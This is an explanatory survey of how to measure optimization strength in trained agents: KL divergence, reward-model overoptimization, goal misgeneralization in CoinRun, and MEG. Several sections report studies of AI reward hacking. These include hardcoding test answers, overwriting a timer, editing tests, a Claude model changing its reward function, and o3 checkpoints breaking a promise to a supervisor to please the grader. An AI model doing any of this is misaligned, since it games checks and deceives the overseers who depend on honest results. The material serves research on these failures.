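Entropy is a poor measure of optimization strength, as a change to the ten-fork maze shows. Suppose every route that starts with a left turn now leads to the prize. An agent that turns left at the first fork and flips a coin at the other nine always gets the prize, even though its choice of route has 9 bits of entropy. An agent that turns right at every fork has zero entropy and never gets the prize.

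High entropy is more informative when a task has only one good solution. In the original maze, only one route leads to the prize, so an agent that spreads its probability over many routes can't reach it reliably. High entropy is therefore evidence against strong optimization for the prize. Low entropy is necessary for reliable success but doesn't guarantee it, since the agent may have settled on any of the other 1,023 routes.

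### Calibration after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training. The model's average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but it became overconfident, even in its wrong answers.

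Jin and colleagues compared the token probabilities in a model's right and wrong answers. Before training, the right answers generally had higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap, so they became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A bonus for low entropy worsened this problem, and a bonus for high entropy reduced it.

The reward rule helps explain the overconfidence. If a right answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 99% or 50%.

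Developers can encourage a model to state its confidence accurately by training it with the Brier score, as *RL-ARC* (2026) does. The score penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its true probability of being right. For example, if that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.4.

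*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that some earlier methods of this kind improved calibration but reduced accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a method that improved both calibration and accuracy in mathematics and coding. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models often start out stating a narrow range of high confidence values, which keeps them from trying others during training. Fine-tuning the models to use a wider range before that training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. A confidence of 0.98 after reinforcement learning may therefore reflect a reward rule that never penalized overconfidence.

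### KL divergence and best-of-n

To compute the KL divergence from the starting model, an assessor samples answers from the trained model, takes the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and averages the results. If Agent B initially chose its route by flipping coins, and training raised the probability of one route from 1/1,024 to 1, the KL divergence is ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats (10 bits). B's score for optimization strength is also 10 bits. But the KL divergence would still be 10 bits if training had taught B a route that leads nowhere.

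Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to see how KL divergence relates to selection. It samples n answers from a model, scores them with a reward function and returns the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, but the returned answers follow a new distribution, which we can treat as a new policy.

To find the KL divergence, give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers has rank u with a density of n × u^(n−1), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

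log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

The average of log u for the best of n answers is −1/n, which gives the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The size of the rewards doesn't affect these numbers. The program picks the same answer if a developer multiplies every reward by a million, cubes it or takes its exponential, because none of these changes affects which answer scores highest. Under a KL penalty, however, the best policy depends on the gaps between rewards.

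*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. It is nearly exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that the n samples almost never contain duplicates. But if a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, perfect selection raises the probability of one answer from 1/2 to 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

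### Reward-model overoptimization

Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Its score is only a proxy for what people want, so the model being trained can increase the score without giving better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the damage grows with optimization. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimized a language model against a proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to increase. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,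 the gold reward was close to:

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats.

Within one method, KL divergence produced smooth, predictable curves. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement or cause the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score. Reward is the better measure here because both methods were increasing the score of the same reward model from the same starting point.

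Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons between answers and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

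√min(log M, K)

At a KL divergence of K nats from the starting model, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. At 1.84 nats, this limit is 1.92σ. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, picking the best of 16 answers by true reward gains about 1.77σ. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data, because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

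Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that adjusts answer probabilities directly. The same KL divergence can therefore be useful or excessive, depending on how much data was used to train the reward model.

### Setting the pressure directly

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments small enough for a computer to find the best policy, so they could set the optimization pressure instead of inferring it from the policy. They defined the pressure as e^(−α), where α is the weight of an entropy bonus. It is near 0 for an agent that acts almost at random and near 1 for one that nearly always takes the best action. They also tried a version where the agent follows a softmax of the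 optimal action values divided by α.

With any entropy bonus, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing α by ten. An agent with a pressure of 0.37 (α = 1) would then behave like one with a pressure of 0.90 (α = 0.1), so pressures can be compared only when the rewards are on the same scale.

Karwowski and colleagues varied the optimization pressure in grid worlds, trees and random environments, using proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by different amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the pressure increased. In most of the others, more pressure on an imperfect proxy did not cause this decline.

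They explain the drop geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, determined by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Training moves the point in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest. If the proxy is similar enough to the true reward, the true return rises too at first. Whenever the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. The researchers used this result to design a rule that stops training early enough to avoid the drop, if the designer can bound the difference between the two rewards.

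### When KL divergence misleads

A model can move far from where it started without getting closer to a goal. Suppose it used to open one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting, and training makes it do so every time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is almost the same as for an agent that chose its turns in the maze by coin flip and then learned the one rewarded route. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes can increase KL divergence without increasing either the proxy reward or the true one.

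Reward can also change a lot when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a nonsensical answer has a one in a million probability, but an error in the reward model gives it a million points. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average reward increases by about 1,000 points. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, and the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence near zero and no real improvement.

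They found no clear sign of such errors in the two reward models they tested. They also searched for inputs that one of these models scored very highly. They estimated that using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would increase the distance from the starting model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The danger may be greater with other reward models.

Chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, weights rare exploits more heavily than KL divergence does. It squares each change in probability, divides the square by the old probability and adds up the results. It is about 1 for the nonsensical answer, the same as for raising an answer from 50% to 100%. KL divergence is more than a hundred times larger for the second change than for the first. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan with learned rewards, cites a proof that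 limiting chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that limiting KL divergence can't.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance from the starting model isn't enough to rank methods by how vulnerable they are to exploiting a scorer's mistakes, because that also depends on where the mistakes are. In one commercial system, an automated judge approved 23.1% of a model's explanations before a prompt change and 80.0% after it, mainly because the model copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model was no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

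Two models that do a task equally well can be at very different distances from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. At the same accuracy on a new task, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning had moved further from the starting model and lost more of their earlier abilities. In a small experiment, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even one, so many different policies were perfect, some close to the starting network and some far from it.

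KL divergence was better at predicting how much the models forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models that had moved further from the starting model forgot less.

An assessor comparing KL divergences also has to check which model's answers the researchers averaged over. Gao and colleagues used the trained model's answers, while Shenfeld and colleagues used the starting model's. For the yes-or-no model under best-of-16, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats by Gao's method and 4.85 by Shenfeld's. The second figure is larger because the starting model gives half its probability to an answer that selection has almost eliminated.

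## Finding out which goal the agent pursues

Measuring optimization strength against the rewarded outcome may use the wrong goal, because a trained agent can pursue something else that happened to lead to reward during training. Suppose Agent B has learned its ten turns through the maze, and the designer then moves the prize to another exit. If B still takes the same ten turns, it scores 10 bits on "reach the old exit" and 0 bits on "reach the prize". An assessor who scored B only on the prize would conclude that it had stopped optimizing, although its behaviour hadn't changed.

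### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known real case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

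They call this goal misgeneralization: under new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. To distinguish it from a loss of skill, they calculate whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like the output of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that found the goal wherever it was. An agent that got stuck when it started from a new place had a probability of only 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. (MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score also has a version for an unknown utility function.)

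A success rate can hide which goal an agent pursues. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues' own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent weakly.

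It can be hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. A different agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

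Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### What the training records could show

In the original training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right take the same actions and get 10 points each. Their returns and advantages are also the same, so training doesn't push the policy from one goal towards the other. If the designers had made the coin worth 10,000 points, both agents would have received 10,000. The two goals can be told apart only in levels where they lead to different actions, and the original training included none.

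The critic's value estimates would have suggested yet another goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. The agent still ran through the wall in all 114 cases. The designers had rewarded the coin, the critic gave its highest values to being at the wall, and the policy went right. The actor alone chooses a PPO agent's actions, so the critic's estimates were a poor guide to what the agent would do.

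### Whether training on reward makes reward the goal

The CoinRun agent pursued something that usually coincided with reward. Some researchers expect more capable agents to pursue reward itself, but in 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that they generally won't. He focused on policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the training code uses reward to update the policy's weights, but the policy need not represent or seek reward.

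In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were probably about finding and picking up trash. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has had no chance to strengthen that motive. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it could then have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and it would put away less trash in future.

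Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent has to reach a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

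Theorems also show that some learning algorithms reach the policy with the highest return. Turner answered that these theorems don't apply to a complicated world, because they require the agent to try everything, which would soon destroy it.

Critics replied that a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that contains its own learning algorithm. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and the left one pays 1 while the right one pays 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the payouts then swap, it keeps pulling the left lever, which fits Turner's account. Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and engineers train it with the same method while the payouts swap from time to time. After training, with its weights frozen, it responds to a swap by pulling the old lever a few more times, getting nothing,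 and switching to the other one, because it has learned to look for whichever lever currently pays.

This shows that policy-gradient training can produce an agent that optimizes reward, but not how often it does so in practice. The network with a memory receives its rewards as input, while a language model trained with GRPO normally doesn't receive the scores of its answers. But a language model can often guess what a grader will check, which may be enough for it to optimize reward.

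### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Turner returned to the question after language models began exploiting loopholes in their tests. He still holds that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He also still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that mainly optimizes its reward signal.

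Turner withdrew one of his original arguments, that reward would have to become the goal early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. Language models have already been trained on text about rewards and AI training when reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They may also have picked up the idea that smart AI systems try to get reward, and may imitate that behavior. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

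Turner argues that models that exploit loopholes don't disprove his view, because people use "reward hacking" for two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, for example by hardcoding the answers that a set of tests expects. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. According to Turner, the known cases are almost all specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led a Claude model towards changing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

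The two can be hard to tell apart. In one reported case, a model that had to make a function run faster instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Whether this was reward tampering depends on whether we count the timer as part of the reward function or as one of its inputs. Some critics also doubt that the distinction matters much, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite.

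Turner points out that even a model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive. If a model writes that it wants a high reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, seeking reward to achieve something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a test that doesn't rely on the model's explanations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The test changes those beliefs in four steps:

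1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style. It writes another 4,600 in which users prefer the opposite style.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model they are testing on all these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.
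4. The researchers count how often each copy uses a given style and subtract one rate from the other.

For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Suppose the first copy has learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second copy has learned the reverse. If the first uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the direction of the grader's preference. A model that followed users would have a gap in the other direction, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

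Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about only one authority, but this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a fictional European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it used comprehensions. When the grader and another authority have opposite preferences, a model can't satisfy both.

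They also tried putting the preferences in the prompt, which would take far fewer resources. This version detected that models favored the grader, but it couldn't show whether the tendency grew during training. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to think about them, and some recognized the conflict as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

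### Tests on models with known targets

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They confirmed each version's target by observing its choices and by asking it directly, although self-reports need testing too. On short Python tasks, the document method identified the right target every time. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favour.

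On three other kinds of coding task, the method again identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers think this version was poorly trained, because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training moved it towards users on all four kinds of task. If so, the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the gap in a single version. Differences between the documents, such as in believability, could also bias a single gap, but they are less likely to explain a change when both versions read the same documents.

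Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, trained two further models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks that offered a choice between comprehensions and loops, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over its conflicts with users, leadership and European law, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack rewards. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

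### Promises and the o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others.

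Another experiment tested whether the agent would break a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. In one task, the agent has to edit a file but can get permission only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the editing tool. It must then break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent broke its promise.

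| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had followed the leadership, the high and low rates would have been reversed. The 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew the model's attention to honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the agent could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

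Late checkpoints may simply make better use of what they read, since they mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning. The gap in the grader's favour still grew when the researchers analysed only the coding-style answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten evaluations. The researchers also haven't tested the grader against an authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide. If late checkpoints just associate code more strongly with graders, that comparison might reveal it.

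The evidence of growth during ordinary training comes from this one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, and did not replicate the effect. This may mean that Olmo did not become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably.

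### What the experiment settles

The o3 results support the critics on one point, that reinforcement learning can produce a language model that acts on information about reward. Nobody rewarded the copies for following the grader's new preferences, just as nobody retrained the network with a memory after the payouts swapped. The late checkpoint still changed its behaviour when it learned that different actions would earn reward, and in this run the tendency grew with training.

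The results don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental one wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would follow the grader in this test, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish them. The difference could matter a great deal if the grader lost its power over the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep pleasing it.

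The results don't disprove Turner's prediction either, because his standard is stricter. To prove him wrong, a model would have to prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and to have learned this from standard training. The late checkpoint met part of this standard when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, since it usually kept its promise and so couldn't finish the task. But an honest model would have done the same, and the checkpoint didn't tamper with anything.

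### Why the reward log looks the same

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it, because the agent's reward fell. The same approach may fail with a reward-seeking model, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward on any task the developer adds to training.

Suppose a developer trains two equally skilled models on 100 tasks. One does what the developer intends, and the other does what it expects the grader to reward. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, both models score 100 and an assessor can't tell them apart from the reward log. If the grader mistakenly rewards something else on five tasks, the model that follows the developer scores 95 and the other still scores 100. An assessor who assumed that the model with the higher reward pursued the developer's goal more strongly would pick the wrong one.

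## Scoring optimization from behaviour

Given a candidate goal, an assessor can measure how strongly an agent's behaviour favours it without relying on the size of the agent's rewards. Researchers have proposed several scores, each of which compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline, such as random choice or a simple machine. The choice of baseline can change the score as much as the agent's behaviour does.

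### Optimization power in bits

The simplest score is optimization power, the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, converted to bits. Agent B scored 10 bits in the ten-fork maze. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. Moving from the top 10% of outcomes to the top 1% adds 3.3 bits, as does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

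The score depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so it stays the same if a designer multiplies every utility by a million. It also doesn't measure how much utility the agent lost by missing the best outcome. A comment on the essay *A universal score for optimizers* compares two agents that each choose from three actions. One has actions worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and takes the one worth 0.9. The other has actions worth 0, 0.1 and 1, and takes the one worth 0.1. Both get the second-best of three outcomes, so both score 0.58 bits.

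The essay's author defended this result by arguing that, in a world without chance, any utility functions that rank outcomes in the same order describe the same preferences. The commenter replied that real agents have to estimate what their actions will lead to. A small error could make an agent prefer an outcome worth 0.9 to one worth 1, but it would take a large error to make it prefer one worth 0.1.

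Attempts to include the size of differences in utility have brought back the problem of scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines a proposal that translates utilities into probabilities and measures optimization in bits. Under this proposal, one bit equals one unit of expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score. The paper also considers measuring each utility from the worst possible outcome. This removes the effect of scale, but adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can change the score.

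### The baseline for optimization power

Counting outcomes makes the score depend on how the assessor lists them. If the assessor counts each route through the maze separately, B scores 10 bits. If the list has only two entries, "prize" and "no prize", B scores 1 bit for the same walk. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses the probability that a default process would do at least as well. If that process is a coin-flipper, the probability is 1/1,024 on either list, so B scores 10 bits.

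The assessor still has to choose the default distribution. A commenter on the review points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same meal can represent very different amounts of optimization. The commenter argues that working out the right default is most of the problem.

Repetition also raises the score. In an example from *A universal score for optimizers*, an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and gets that many points. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, which gives 1.74 bits. If it picks 8 twice, 15 of the 100 possible pairs total at least 16, which gives 2.74 bits. The score keeps rising with each round, although the agent only repeats a fairly good choice. A commenter suggests comparing the agent with randomly chosen computer programs instead of random actions. A short program that always picks 9 would have a fixed probability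 of being chosen and would always beat the agent, so the agent's score could not grow without limit.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it may seem. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. One commenter objects that this leaves out how likely the outcome would be if an optimizer were present. If every optimizer that could be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. To judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal, we also need to know how we would expect it to behave if it were.

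### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues include this expectation in their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. To compute MEG for a known utility function, an assessor does the following:

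1. For each average utility that an agent could attain, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the maximum entropy policy for that level.
2. From this set, choose the policy that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a predictor that gives every action the same probability.

Because the set covers every level of competence, an agent can perform poorly and still get a positive score. Making each policy as random as possible avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well the agent achieves it. These policies are the softmax policies described earlier, and they differ between utility levels only in the rationality parameter, beta.

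In the researchers' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, for an average utility of 0.6. The maximum entropy policy with that average utility also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The softmax formula gives this policy when beta is log 2, about 0.69, because the two action values differ by 2 and e^(2 log 2) = 4, which matches odds of 80 to 20.

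Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual move. Here it is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin-flip prediction has an accuracy of log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. The table shows some other mice.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best beta | Accuracy | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
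| 95% | 1.47 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 | 0.69 |

The last two rows show that MEG gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and neither is likely to be acting by accident. If the distinction matters, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than a random policy.

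### Why beta has to be refitted

A simpler method would keep beta at 1 and put the utility function directly into the softmax. Its result would depend on the scale of the utilities, which is the mistake of treating reward magnitude as a measure of effort. For the perfect mouse, the utility function U gives the correct move a probability of 0.88 and an accuracy of −0.13. Doubling every utility raises the probability to 0.98 and the accuracy to −0.018. The mouse would seem to pursue 2U harder than U, although both represent the same preferences.

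The error goes the other way for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Mouse | Accuracy for U, beta fixed at 1 | Accuracy for 2U, beta fixed at 1 | MEG for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | −0.13 | −0.018 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | −0.53 | −0.82 | 0.19 |

With 2U and a beta of 1, the model predicts that the mouse will miss the cheese less than 2% of the time, but the mouse misses 20% of the time. The prediction is so overconfident that a coin flip would be more accurate. Refitting beta removes both errors. When the utilities double, the best beta for this mouse halves from 0.69 to 0.35, which gives the same policy and the same score.

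An algorithm can find the best beta by comparing the model's average utility with the mouse's. At a beta of 0, the model's average is 0, below the mouse's 0.6, so the algorithm raises beta. At a beta of 1, the model's average is 0.76, so the algorithm lowers beta. The averages match at a beta of 0.69. In tasks with several decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last decision to compute the soft Q-values for each beta it tries. Accuracy has only one peak as beta changes, so the algorithm can't settle on the wrong beta. For a perfect mouse, beta would rise forever, but the score would approach 0.69.

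If the assessor doesn't know the goal, the program can search over utility functions too. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. They represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust its weights together with beta. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

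### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one extra square towards the cliff. The goal gives 10 points per step, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

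In one experiment, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fell, as it should, when more of the best policy's actions were replaced with random ones. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for a fitted utility function. With 50%, the values were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 70% or more, both were close to zero.

The low score of 2.4 is still surprising for an agent that usually takes the best action. The score is probably low because a random step near the cliff loses a lot of utility. A softmax policy rarely makes mistakes that large, so to match the agent's average utility it has to make many small ones, which the agent doesn't make. A low score can therefore mean that an agent's mistakes differ from those of a softmax policy.

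In the other experiment, they made the goal easier by extending it to two, three or four squares, and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal, but the score for the true reward fell by more than half between one square and three, then rose slightly. When more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. The fitted scores stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares explains its path better than the true reward does. The fitted score in the first row is lower than the score for the true reward, so the search doesn't always find the best utility function.

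### What MEG can miss

The choice of goal can affect a score as much as a change in behaviour. Agent C, which flips a coin only at the last fork of the maze, has a MEG of about 4 bits for reaching the prize, compared with 10 for B. C's score is this low because a near miss counts as a complete failure. If the goal is instead to match B's list of turns at as many forks as possible, C scores 7.1 bits.

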